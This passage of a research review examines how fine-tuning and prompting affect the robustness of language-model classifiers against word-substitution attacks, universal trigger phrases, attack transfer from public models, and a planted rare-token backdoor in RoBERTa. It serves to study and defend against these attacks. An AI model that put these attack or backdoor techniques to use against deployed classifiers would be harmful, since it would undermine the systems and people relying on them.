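| GPT-2-large | 46.0 → 45.6 | 43.0 → 44.4 | 43.7 → 44.4 | 6 |
| BERT-base | 43.6 → 55.8 | 47.0 → 51.6 | 49.0 → 51.5 | 11 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 → 51.3 | 50.0 → 49.5 | 49.1 → 51.6 | 9 |
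| RoBERTa-base | 46.5 → 55.7 | 34.8 → 44.5 | 43.1 → 46.9 | 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.3 → 46.3 | 35.5 → 47.4 | 36.0 → 40.3 | 8 |
| GPT-2-XL (LoRA) | 50.9 → 55.1 | 52.7 → 54.7 | 44.8 → 46.5 | 9 |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 57.5 → 61.1 | 67.7 → 58.7 | 42.6 → 49.9 | 7 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 51.4 → 51.9 | 59.1 → 51.3 | 39.6 → 43.2 | 5 |

The success rate rose in 25 of the 30 cells, and the average change across all 30 was an increase of 3.2 points. This is much less than the 16.84 points in the BERT-type pairs from Hugging Face. Turbal and colleagues mostly give relative changes, which look larger. In their text, they report a 20.4% increase for GPT-2 on hate speech, but in their table that figure is for gender bias, where the rate rose by 8.1 points. On hate speech it rose by 0.9 points.

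Higher accuracy doesn't explain every rise in attack success. Training BERT-base to detect political bias before gender bias raised TextFooler's success rate from 61.8% to 77.3%, but clean accuracy on gender bias barely changed (76.8% with direct training and 76.5% with political bias first).

The 12 comparisons for each model aren't independent, however, because they use only three directly trained classifiers as baselines, each in four comparisons. RoBERTa-base's baseline on political bias was unusually robust, with an attack success rate of 34.8%, so all four comparisons with it would tend to show a rise. Turbal and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, which could be several points with 600 training examples. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because it recurs in most models, but the figures for individual models are not.

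The results with LoRA are mixed. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and Turbal and colleagues used it for the three models with more than a billion parameters. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the attack success rate rose in only five of 12 comparisons (41.7%). On political bias, it fell by 7.8 points for Phi-2 and by 9.0 for Google's Gemma 2B. These two had the highest baselines in the table, so part of the fall may be due to baselines that were high by chance. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size, because all of the larger models were trained with LoRA and none of the smaller ones were.

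In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Turbal and colleagues trained one BERT model on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, and tested it again on all three at the end. The later model looked more robust on hate speech, where A2T's success rate fell from 30.6% to 21.6%, but its clean accuracy there also fell, from 78.1% to 69.9%.

The lower success rate could come entirely from this loss of accuracy. A2T flipped 23.8% of all test texts before the further training and 14.9% afterwards. That drop of 8.9 points is close to the model's 8.1-point loss of clean accuracy. The model may have started to misclassify the texts that were easiest to flip, and the success rate excludes texts that are already misclassified. Accuracy under attack hardly changed (54.3% before and 55.0% after).

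The success rate on gender bias, the last task in the sequence, rose from 30.5% to 33.1% between two tests that apparently measured the same model, since no training came between them. Many of the changes in the larger experiment are no bigger than this, so they may be noise.

### Frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same model

The most direct way to isolate the effect of fine-tuning is to run the same attacks on two versions of the same model, one frozen with a simple classifier on top and one fully fine-tuned.

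In *SCAT*, Wu and Yeung (2023) did this with BERT, but first gave it additional pre-training on unlabelled texts. For each text, their program made two versions by replacing random words, and a third by replacing the words that mattered most to the training loss with words that BERT predicted from the context. The model then learned to give all three versions similar vectors. The substitutions in the third version resemble those of TextFooler and BERT-Attack, so the model had been trained on the kind of edit later used to attack it.

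The table shows percent accuracy on 1,000 texts per dataset, before and after each attack. DBpedia contains Wikipedia summaries in 14 categories. BERT-Attack ran with its antonym filter. "Share kept" is again the share of correct answers that stayed correct after the attack.

| Dataset and attack | Frozen, linear layer on top | Share kept | Fully fine-tuned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 91.7 → 43.8 | 48% | 95.4 → 21.5 | 23% |
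| AG News, BERT-Attack | 91.7 → 57.9 | 63% | 95.4 → 33.7 | 35% |
| DBpedia, TextFooler | 98.3 → 48.5 | 49% | 99.4 → 36.7 | 37% |
| DBpedia, BERT-Attack | 98.3 → 75.1 | 76% | 99.4 → 63.2 | 64% |

The frozen version was harder to fool every time, although it was less accurate on unmodified texts. The same was true of a network that started from random weights and had only this special pre-training. The frozen versions' average advantage in accuracy under attack was 12.7 points over both datasets, both starting points and all versions of the attacks. Wu and Yeung report 16.7 points, but that figure matches the average for AG News alone.

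The frozen and fine-tuned models didn't get exactly the same texts right, but this can't explain the gap on AG News. They must have had at least 871 correct answers in common out of 1,000. Under TextFooler's attack, the frozen model still classified at least 392 of those 871 texts (45%) correctly, while the fine-tuned model classified at most 215 (25%) correctly.

Fine-tuning removed most of the robustness gained from the special pre-training. An ordinary BERT that Wu and Yeung fine-tuned on AG News scored 16.6% under TextFooler. The specially pre-trained BERT scored 43.8% when frozen but only 21.5% after fine-tuning. Under BERT-Attack with the antonym filter, the specially pre-trained BERT scored 33.7% after fine-tuning, below the ordinary BERT's 41.7%.

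Answering the question would require attacking an ordinary BERT with frozen weights, which Wu and Yeung didn't do. An ordinary pre-trained model may therefore be less robust than this one was before fine-tuning. Wu and Yeung also tested a frozen BERT whose additional pre-training used only random replacements, and it kept 38.1% accuracy under TextFooler, so most of the gain doesn't require deliberately searching for damaging words. But this model had also learned to ignore replaced words, and they didn't attack a fine-tuned version of it.

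The fine-tuning was also unusually long, at 50 passes over the data, whereas three were enough for the original BERT. Wu and Yeung kept the version with the best accuracy on a validation set. A shorter run might change the weights less and preserve more of the robustness. They also didn't repeat either side of this comparison with another random seed, although the frozen model's results on AG News varied by only one or two points between runs in their main experiment.

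Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, made a similar comparison with LSTMs, an older technology. They trained the LSTMs to detect fake news, starting from GloVe word vectors that stayed frozen in one version and changed during training in the other. Their attack replaced words with close neighbours in GloVe. When it could choose among 20 neighbours and change up to 20% of the words, it made 75.3% of real articles look fake to the frozen version and 89.3% to the fine-tuned one. It made 54.1% of fake articles look real to the frozen version and 70.5% to the fine-tuned one.

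The fine-tuned version was easier to fool in all 12 combinations of settings, by an average of 11.5 points. This is similar to the result for BERT, but in the other version only the word vectors were frozen. The LSTM on top learned the task from scratch in both versions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens inside a pre-trained transformer.

Liu, An and Qiu (2022), in *Y-Tuning*, claim that their classifier is more robust because it leaves the pre-trained model frozen. However, their attacks on SST-2 and textual entailment compare it only with another classifier on top of a frozen model, never with a fully fine-tuned one. Attacks on their classifier had success rates 5 to 15 points lower than attacks on the other. That difference is about as large as the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models in the other experiments, so the choice of classifier on top can decide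 whether a frozen model looks more robust than a fine-tuned one.

In *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, Han, Pang and Wu (2021) froze the pre-trained layers and inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, between them. They trained the adapters first on unlabelled task texts and then on labelled ones, and report better robustness than with ordinary fine-tuning. Adapters change the vectors inside the network even though the old weights stay the same, so this compares two ways of tuning a model rather than a tuned model with the original. The extra training on unlabelled texts may also account for some of the gain.

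The comparisons make it likely that full fine-tuning loses some robustness that a frozen model would keep, but it is unclear how much an ordinary BERT or RoBERTa loses. Freezing the model also lowers clean accuracy, by 3.7 points on AG News in Wu and Yeung's experiment, and can lower it much more on harder tasks. With BART, another pre-trained model, Liu and colleagues' frozen classifiers scored 16 or 17 points below the fine-tuned one on a small entailment dataset.

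### Do attacks on the upstream model still work downstream?

An attacker can attack a public model without querying the company's classifier that was fine-tuned from it, but this helps only if the results carry over. The simplest approach is to submit the same altered text to the fine-tuned classifier. The attacker can also note which original texts the public model was easily made to misclassify, then search for new alterations of those texts that fool the fine-tuned classifier. This is much less of a shortcut because the new search needs feedback from that classifier.

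Qin and colleagues' figures appear to describe new searches. They measure how often an attack that succeeded on an original text upstream also succeeds on that text downstream. The paper's introduction gives this rate as 71.3%, but its results section gives 78.57% without explaining the difference. The paper uses the second figure when discussing what attackers could do.

The paper reports a 58.24% success rate on ordinary texts, so choosing texts that were vulnerable upstream adds about 20 points, or 13 if the lower figure is right. If 58.24% is the downstream average over the same ten pairs, the upstream average is 12.60 points lower, at 45.6%. For the overall rate to be 58.24%, attacks must then have succeeded downstream on roughly 41% of the texts that had resisted them upstream, compared with 79% of those that had been vulnerable.

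This doesn't prove that the downstream model inherited its weak points. Some texts, such as a review that is only just positive, are easy to flip for almost any classifier. Attacks on them would succeed against both models even if the models were unrelated. To find out whether the weak points were inherited, Qin and colleagues would have to repeat the test with an unrelated classifier and see whether the upstream model predicts the downstream model's failures better than that classifier does.

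A text altered to fool one classifier can also fool another that doesn't share its upstream model. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied how this transfer depends on a model's architecture, the way it splits text into tokens, its word vectors and its capacity. They used a genetic algorithm to find a group of models that can be used together to create adversarial examples that fool almost all existing models. An attacker with such a group may not need to know which upstream model the target came from.

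A text altered to fool just one model is less likely to fool others. *FireBERT* (2020) describes TextFooler as overfitting to the model it attacks, and suggests that the attack may exploit that model's particular weights. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that BERT correctly classified nearly all the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its texts often lie just past one classifier's decision boundary, and another classifier can easily classify them correctly.

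A copy of the target classifier is more useful to an attacker than the pre-trained model the target was tuned from, because the copy imitates the target on its own task, while the pre-trained model hasn't been trained to classify spam, for example. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes work by He and colleagues, who attacked an online service built on BERT. They generated adversarial examples on a copied model, and many of these also fooled the service.

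Pal and Tople used pre-trained BERT to guide an attack on a BERT fake-news detector. They had fine-tuned the detector at a very low learning rate, so they expected its internal vectors to stay close to those of the pre-trained model. They took a real article that the detector classified correctly with high confidence and added its sentences one by one to short fake articles. As they did so, the fake articles' vectors in the pre-trained model moved towards the real article's vector, and the detector's accuracy on the fake articles fell from 100% to 61%.

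Another experiment in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation. The detector had learned to treat short texts as fake, because 72% of the real training articles reached BERT's maximum input length and only 45% of the fake ones did. Shortening real articles cut its accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%. Adding any sentences to a fake article makes it longer, so this detector would be more likely to classify it as real. Adding equally long passages from other fake articles would have shown how much the pre-trained vectors contributed. The correct label for a text that is half fake and half genuine is also somewhat uncertain.

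Attacks on a pre-trained model carry over more clearly to classifiers built from it when the models are image models. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples (2023)*, attacks built on 14 pre-trained image models succeeded on four downstream tasks, even though the attacker had no knowledge of the pre-training or downstream data. But the downstream users in these tests had trained only a linear layer on top of the same network the attacker had worked on, which is about the easiest case for an attacker.

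### Triggers built on the pre-trained model alone

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, tested whether an attacker can work with nothing but a pre-trained language model and ordinary text. The attack targets the model's ability to predict hidden words. They took sentences from Wikipedia, masked one word in each, and searched for a short trigger t that makes RoBERTa-large as bad as possible at predicting the missing word. The trigger minimises

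L(t) = average over all sentences of log P(correct word | sentence with t inserted)

The search works like the one for universal triggers, but it needs no labelled data and no knowledge of the downstream task. It found phrases such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues think these phrases work because RoBERTa's training data contained remnants of web pages and the model learned odd associations with them.

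They then tried the triggers on classifiers for fake reviews, fake news, hate speech, film reviews (two datasets) and news topics. The first set of classifiers used prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model answers by filling in a missing word. For a film review, the prompt was "It was [mask]" followed by the review. Training changed all the weights but used only 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. An attack counted as successful if any of three triggers changed a correct prediction.

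Conventional fine-tuning doesn't involve predicting a word, so Xu and colleagues had to search for triggers differently. They looked for triggers that moved the start token's vector, which feeds the classification head, as far as possible in the pre-trained model. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks, with randomly chosen words for comparison. For prompt-based fine-tuning, the rates are for the triggers they had optimised for position relative to the mask.

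| Type of fine-tuning | Trigger length | Random words | Triggers from the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 3 tokens | 12.4% | 36.0% |
| Prompt-based | 5 tokens | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| Conventional | 3 tokens | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Conventional | 5 tokens | 7.0% | 9.3% |

With prompt-based fine-tuning, the attack transferred well. Half of the correct predictions changed under at least one of three fixed trigger phrases that nobody had tested on the classifier. With conventional fine-tuning, the triggers were hardly better than random words at changing predictions, and the shorter ones were slightly worse.

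This is good evidence that a weakness of a pre-trained model can survive fine-tuning, at least when the classifier still does the pre-training task. It is weaker evidence that conventional fine-tuning removes the weakness, because the two searches had different aims. Devlin and colleagues noted that the vector of BERT's start token has little meaning before fine-tuning, so looking for phrases that move this vector in the pre-trained model may be a poor way to find triggers. In Xu and colleagues' plots, fine-tuning shifted the vector drastically, while the trigger barely affected it. A different search might find a phrase that fools both types of classifier.

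The success rates also varied widely with the prompt. For five-token triggers on news topics, the average was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38 points across four templates. Templates that put the mask inside a proper phrase were more robust than ones that just put it next to the text. More training examples weakened the triggers, so the 49.9% applies to classifiers with very little task data and would probably be lower for those trained on thousands of examples.

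Triggers found on RoBERTa-large also worked on prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large, where the five-token triggers had an average success rate of 41%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which pre-trained model the target was built from, and the weakness isn't specific to one set of pre-trained weights. The triggers may transfer because the two models share some training data, or because both were trained to predict masked words.

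Prompt-based fine-tuning was the safer method in Raman and colleagues' tests with word substitutions, although Xu and colleagues' triggers show a disadvantage. A classifier that stays close to its pre-trained model may keep more of that model's robustness, but an attacker can prepare for it more easily by studying the public model. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, so they don't show which effect would matter more for a given classifier.

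Weaknesses carry over most strongly when the attacker can tamper with the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pre-training so that each of six rare tokens, such as "cf" and "qt", forced the vector at the mask to a fixed value. Prompt-based classifiers built from this model had normal accuracy on clean texts, but the planted tokens changed their predictions 99.5% of the time on average. Training on 128 examples per class instead of 16 made little difference. This is a deliberately planted weakness, or backdoor, so its success rate doesn't measure how vulnerable a pre-trained model is when nobody has tampered with it.

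A filter that removed words whose deletion made the text more probable according to GPT-2 worked fairly well against the natural triggers. On short film reviews, it reduced the success rate of five-token triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. It was much less effective against the planted tokens, which still succeeded 79.7% of the time on the same reviews.

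## Is a prompted model harder to fool than a fine-tuned classifier?

Prompted chat models make fewer errors than fine-tuned classifiers on texts built to fool such classifiers. On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 classified 78% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 66% for the best fine-tuned model. Much of that lead may come from the choice of texts, because GPT-4 scored only 56% on texts built to fool a small chat model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two kinds of model also differ in size, earlier training and how well they do the task.

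### What differs besides fine-tuning

A prompted classifier gets its task through written instructions. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked the model to label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative in one word. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, and the reply is ordinary generated text. A fine-tuned classifier has usually been trained on thousands of labelled reviews, and its classification head can output only the permitted classes.

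The prompted models are usually much larger. The GPT-3 models in the ChatGPT experiment have 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT. Most of them have also had instruction training, further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. This is a form of fine-tuning, so a chat model is a poor substitute for a model that has only been pre-trained. Its training data may even include the test. Wang, Hu and colleagues note that ChatGPT may have learned from all of GLUE, the source of AdvGLUE's texts.

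Prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers also differ in clean accuracy. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 pre-trained models, which classified from examples, on tampered prompts. Models with a clean accuracy below 70% tolerated almost no tampering, whatever their size. Above that threshold, robustness mostly grew with capacity. Instruction training helped small models reach the threshold but didn't cause the trend above it.

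The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tried three prompts for each task. With a fuller task description, GPT-3.5's accuracy at recognising duplicate questions fell from 85% to 61% on unmodified texts and from 82% to 56% on adversarial ones. The averages over all tasks differed by only about four points, so the paper concludes that the prompt has no significant influence on robustness, but the 26-point loss on adversarial texts would matter to a developer who needs to detect duplicate questions.

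A better prompt can also improve robustness with little change in clean accuracy. *RoCoIns* (2024) rewrote the instructions in the style of program code, which raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy by 4.3 points on adversarial texts and 0.5 points on clean texts. A robustness figure for a prompted model therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

### Texts built to fool BERT and RoBERTa

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and nine other models on AdvGLUE's development set, which has 78 to 148 texts per task. The table gives some of these models' error rates on the adversarial texts, as percentages. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions are duplicates. In the last three tasks, it judges whether one text follows from another or answers it.

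| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 66.9 | 39.7 | 64.5 | 46.6 | 60.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 |
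| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 |

ChatGPT made the fewest errors on every task, though it beat Flan-T5 by only one text on SST-2. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, because BLOOM is just as large and did no better than guessing. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had the same error rates as BLOOM on all five tasks, which suggests that both models gave the same answer to nearly every text.

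The experiment included no classifier fine-tuned for each task, although people often cite it as evidence that prompting beats fine-tuning. DeBERTa had learned only textual entailment, and the researchers applied it to the other tasks without further training. That probably explains why it did worse than guessing on film reviews.

Wang, Hu and colleagues call their figures attack success rates, but the figures match error rates over all the texts. On SST-2, for example, 39.9% is 59 errors out of 148. ChatGPT might have got some of those 59 texts wrong even without the edits.

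*DecodingTrust* fills both gaps, because it reports clean accuracy and includes the best fine-tuned model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard. The table gives average accuracy in percent with the simplest prompt. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Clean texts | AdvGLUE | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.7 | 65.8 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 79.1 | 67.4 | 85% |
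| GPT-4, prompted | 87.6 | 78.2 | 89% |

GPT-4 was less accurate than the fine-tuned model on clean texts but much more accurate on adversarial ones. Changing a single word could still fool it. In one sentence, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" made it give the wrong sentiment.

Whether GPT-3.5 was harder to fool than the fine-tuned model depends on the measure. On MNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 10 points between clean and adversarial texts, while the fine-tuned model's fell 28. But the fine-tuned model was so much more accurate on clean texts that it still got more of the adversarial texts right (64.0%, against 57.7% for GPT-3.5).

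Prompted models can also fail to give a usable answer. When the prompt warned that an adversary might have altered the text, GPT-3.5 answered outside the permitted options for 9.8% of adversarial texts and 2.6% of clean ones. Sometimes it replied that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. A moderation system could send such texts to a human reviewer, which is safer than acting on a confident wrong label, but the benchmark gives credit only for correct answers.

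The main problem is that nobody ran these attacks against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from texts that fooled fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models, which puts other fine-tuned models of that type at a disadvantage. GPT-4 may have done better simply because it makes different mistakes.

### Texts built to fool chat models

*DecodingTrust* tested this with a second dataset, AdvGLUE++. The researchers ran five word-level attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on three open chat models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. These models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, all descend from Meta's LLaMA. A prompted model has no class scores, so the attacks used the probability it assigned to each permitted answer. The researchers then gave the resulting texts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with these accuracies in percent:

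| Models the texts were built to fool | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 |

GPT-4 now lost 24 to 32 points compared with clean texts, about as much as the best fine-tuned model had lost on AdvGLUE. The two datasets contain different kinds of edits, but the gap between GPT-4's results on them remains when only word-level attacks are counted. GPT-4 got 20% of AdvGLUE's word-level examples wrong and 41% of those built to fool Alpaca.

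Each kind of model therefore did badly on texts that had fooled similar models. *DecodingTrust* gives no score for a fine-tuned classifier on AdvGLUE++, so the comparison is incomplete. If fine-tuned models did well on AdvGLUE++, that would be strong evidence that the choice of texts determines which kind looks more robust.

The losses on AdvGLUE++ may also be partly due to wrong labels. On film reviews, GPT-4 got 77% to 85% right on AdvGLUE++, compared with 70% on AdvGLUE. The losses came mostly from tasks with two texts. On duplicate questions, its accuracy fell from 92% on AdvGLUE to 23% on the AdvGLUE++ texts built to fool Alpaca, far below chance. Changing one word in a question can easily change whether it means the same as another question, so some answers marked wrong may be correct for the altered questions.

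Attacks aimed directly at a prompted model can be much more effective. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) turned between 47% and 97% of GPT-4o's correct answers into errors, depending on the task. An older attack with unguided edits changed at most about 1%. So a prompted model that resists an older attack may still be easy to fool with a newer one.

Large models are also vulnerable after fine-tuning. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports direct attacks on LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned as a classifier, a model about 20 times the size of BERT-large. BERT-Attack fooled it in 76% to 84% of cases across six datasets. These results don't show whether a prompted or a fine-tuned model is harder to fool, since the attacks, tasks and models all differ.

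*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) compares newer models on the same altered texts. The researchers had GPT-4o disguise maths problems at three levels of difficulty, and the classifiers had to recognise that the requests were still about maths. At the hardest level, the problems looked like software bug reports.

| Classifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
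| GPT-5, prompted | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano, prompted | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, statistical method without training | 92% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, statistical method without training | 36% | 27% | 0% |

Small networks trained to classify on top of the two Qwen3 models lost accuracy sharply on these texts. This favours methods without task training, but the strongest prompted model is also the most capable one in the test, which may explain its result. The prompted GPT-5-Nano did worse than the untrained method on Qwen3-32B at the medium level, so prompting alone doesn't guarantee robustness. GPT-4o produced the disguises from fixed instructions, and no program searched for the version most likely to fool each classifier.

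### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Researchers can remove the difference in model size by training the same model in several ways. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) does this with a 235-million-parameter version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT. It compares conventional fine-tuning on all the labelled data with methods that use only 64 labelled examples per class. Three of these methods are forms of prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model answers by filling in a word.

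The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary GLUE texts and on AdvGLUE. The first two columns of figures are averages over six test sets. The relative drop is the share of the average GLUE accuracy that is lost on AdvGLUE.

| Training method | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Relative drop | SST-2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, all labels | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% | 95.2 → 66.8 |
| Conventional, 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% | 85.6 → 56.2 |
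| One prompt plus worked examples (LM-BFF) | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% | 94.0 → 54.1 |
| Several prompts, combined (PET) | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% | 93.4 → 61.7 |
| PET plus unlabelled texts (iPET) | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% | 93.4 → 65.9 |

Conventional fine-tuning on 64 examples per class is the most robust method when measured by relative drop in score, but the resulting model had hardly learned some of the tasks. On RTE, a two-class task, it scored 56.9% on clean texts and 53.3% on adversarial ones, both close to guessing.

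The results on SST-2 are easier to interpret because most methods had similar clean accuracy there. LM-BFF was about one point less accurate than full fine-tuning on ordinary reviews, but almost 13 points less accurate on adversarial ones. PET and iPET recovered much of that difference. Combining several prompts probably helps because an edit that misleads the model with one prompt may not work with another.

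More labelled data also helped on film reviews. When Nookala and colleagues increased LM-BFF's training data from 64 to 256 examples per class, its accuracy on AdvGLUE rose from 54.1% to 63.1%, while clean accuracy barely changed. They report that the relative drop from clean to AdvGLUE accuracy shrinks with more examples on both tasks they tested, but their figures for MNLI show it growing from 29% with 16 examples per class to 36% with 256, because clean accuracy rose faster than accuracy on AdvGLUE.

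These results are evidence against the idea that every additional labelled example makes a classifier easier to fool. They don't show how fine-tuning affects the robustness of a pre-trained model, because every method in the table changes the model's weights. They also come from AdvGLUE's fixed texts, whereas Raman and colleagues' full-data result, which favoured the fill-in-the-word format, does not.

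### Fine-tuning for maths or code

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, come closest to a before-and-after test of prompted models. They tested base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 on AdvGLUE++ before and after fine-tuning them on either mathematical reasoning or programming. They did the same with Qwen2.5 7B. Base models have had only pre-training, while chat models have also had instruction training.

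The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the adversarial texts. Each cell below gives this drop in percentage points before fine-tuning, then after training on maths and on code.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B base | 0.1 → 34.5 / 34.4 | 9.9 → 1.0 / 4.5 | 4.7 → 9.5 / 1.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B chat | 22.1 → 36.5 / 22.6 | 34.5 → 8.0 / 40.1 | 17.7 → 24.7 / 30.3 |
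| LLaMA-2 13B base | 18.8 → 25.8 / 40.0 | 37.5 → 6.8 / 23.2 | 6.8 → 24.6 / 28.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B chat | 41.6 → 41.7 / 50.4 | 32.6 → 41.6 / 56.1 | 31.4 → 34.6 / 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9 → 22.7 / 24.0 | 63.4 → 61.5 / 64.4 | 23.7 → 35.1 / 30.3 |

For LLaMA-2, the drop grew in 17 of 24 comparisons: all eight on film reviews, six of eight on MNLI, and three of eight on duplicate questions. The average increase was 5.6 points. For Qwen2.5, the drop grew in five of six comparisons, but only the increases on MNLI were large.

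The two largest increases, where the drop grew from 0.1 to over 34 points, are probably misleading. A drop of almost zero can mean that a model is very robust or that it was already guessing before the attack. Clean accuracy would show which is true, but Asante and colleagues' robustness tables don't include it. Guessing seems more likely for a base model with no instruction training. Excluding these two comparisons, the average increase for LLaMA-2 is 2.9 points.

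The results for compressed models show the same problem. A heavily compressed Qwen2.5 dropped by only 0.015 points on film reviews, and the paper treats such results as improved robustness. Yet similarly compressed versions of LLaMA-2 13B answered only about 13% of simple moral questions correctly, although each had only two possible answers.

Chat models had larger drops than base models in five of six comparisons. Asante and colleagues suggest that chat models comply with attacks because they have learned to follow instructions. That may explain jailbreaks, but a synonym or a typing error contains no instruction. Two other explanations fit at least as well. Chat models may have higher clean accuracy, which leaves more room for a drop, and AdvGLUE++ may be harder for them because it consists of texts that fooled other chat models descended from LLaMA.

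This fine-tuning was for different tasks from the ones in the test. The experiment shows that training a model on maths or code can affect how it classifies text from a prompt, but not whether fine-tuning a model on film reviews makes it easier to fool about film reviews.

To answer this question, researchers would have to test the same model as a prompted classifier and after fine-tuning on the same task. They would need to run a new attack against each version and compare the results on texts that both versions classified correctly before the attack. LLaMA-2 7B has been tested in both forms, but in separate papers and with different kinds of attack. Direct attacks on the fine-tuned version succeeded about 80% of the time, while the prompted version was tested on fixed texts built to fool other models. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

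## Which parts of fine-tuning cause the weakness?

The randomly initialised classification head is the best-supported cause. When researchers shrank the head, removed it or fitted it before the rest of the training, RoBERTa's accuracy on yes/no questions under the TextFooler attack rose from 28% to about 37%. Three other causes are plausible but less well tested. If fine-tuning damages the pre-trained weights, freezing most of them should help, but classifiers trained this way were more robust in some experiments and less robust in others.

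| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The random classification head | A smaller head, or one fitted in advance, makes the classifier harder to fool |
| A mismatch between pre-training and classification | Answering by filling in a word helps, even compared with a good head |
| Changes to the internal layers | Classifiers whose layers change less are harder to fool |
| Shortcuts in small datasets | More data, or data without the shortcut, makes the classifier harder to fool |

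Most of the experiments compare several ways of fine-tuning the same model, so they don't need a substitute for the pre-trained model. They can show which way harms robustness least, but not how robust the pre-trained model was.

### Classifying by filling in a word

The most informative experiments come from Raman and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa without a classification head. For each BoolQ question, they added a short template with a blank, such as "The answer is ___", to the passage and question. RoBERTa then scored every word in its vocabulary for the blank, as in pre-training, and they compared the scores of "true" and "false".

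The full method uses several templates and can use several answer words per class. If z_t(a) is the score of word a with template t, A_k is the set of answer words for class k, and there are T templates, the score of the class is

score(k) = (1/T) Σ_t max_{a ∈ A_k} z_t(a)

For each class, the program takes the score of the best answer word in each template and averages these scores over the templates. It then picks the class with the highest average. Training uses the whole labelled dataset and updates all the weights. Earlier work had mostly used prompts with a handful of examples or with a frozen model. Raman and colleagues suggest that nobody had combined prompts with full training because it hardly improves clean accuracy.

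This method differs from standard fine-tuning in at least three ways: it has no randomly initialized head, it keeps the pre-training task, and it averages over templates. Comparing the two complete methods can't separate the effects of these differences, so the researchers also tested versions with only some of them.

### Repairing the head

RoBERTa's standard head has a random layer of 768 × 768 weights followed by a small random output layer. Raman and colleagues changed it in four ways:

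- **Smaller head.** They removed the large layer, which leaves 768 new weights per class.
- **No new head.** They applied RoBERTa's own word-prediction layer to the vector of the start token and compared the scores of the answer words there.
- **Head fitted first.** They fitted a logistic regression to the start token's vectors while RoBERTa was frozen, used the result as a small head, and only then fine-tuned everything.
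- **Output layer fitted first.** They did the same but kept the large random layer underneath.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after TextFooler's attack, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 80.6 → 28.2 | 94.5 → 42.9 |
| Smaller head | 81.3 → 37.4 | 93.7 → 46.7 |
| No new head | 82.4 → 36.5 | 94.7 → 47.2 |
| Head fitted first | 81.6 → 37.5 | 94.5 → 46.5 |
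| Output layer fitted first, large layer random | 81.3 → 33.9 | 94.5 → 44.2 |
| Prompt-based, one template | 81.9 → 35.9 | 94.6 → 48.6 |
| Prompt-based, two templates | 82.3 → 37.4 | 94.5 → 50.8 |
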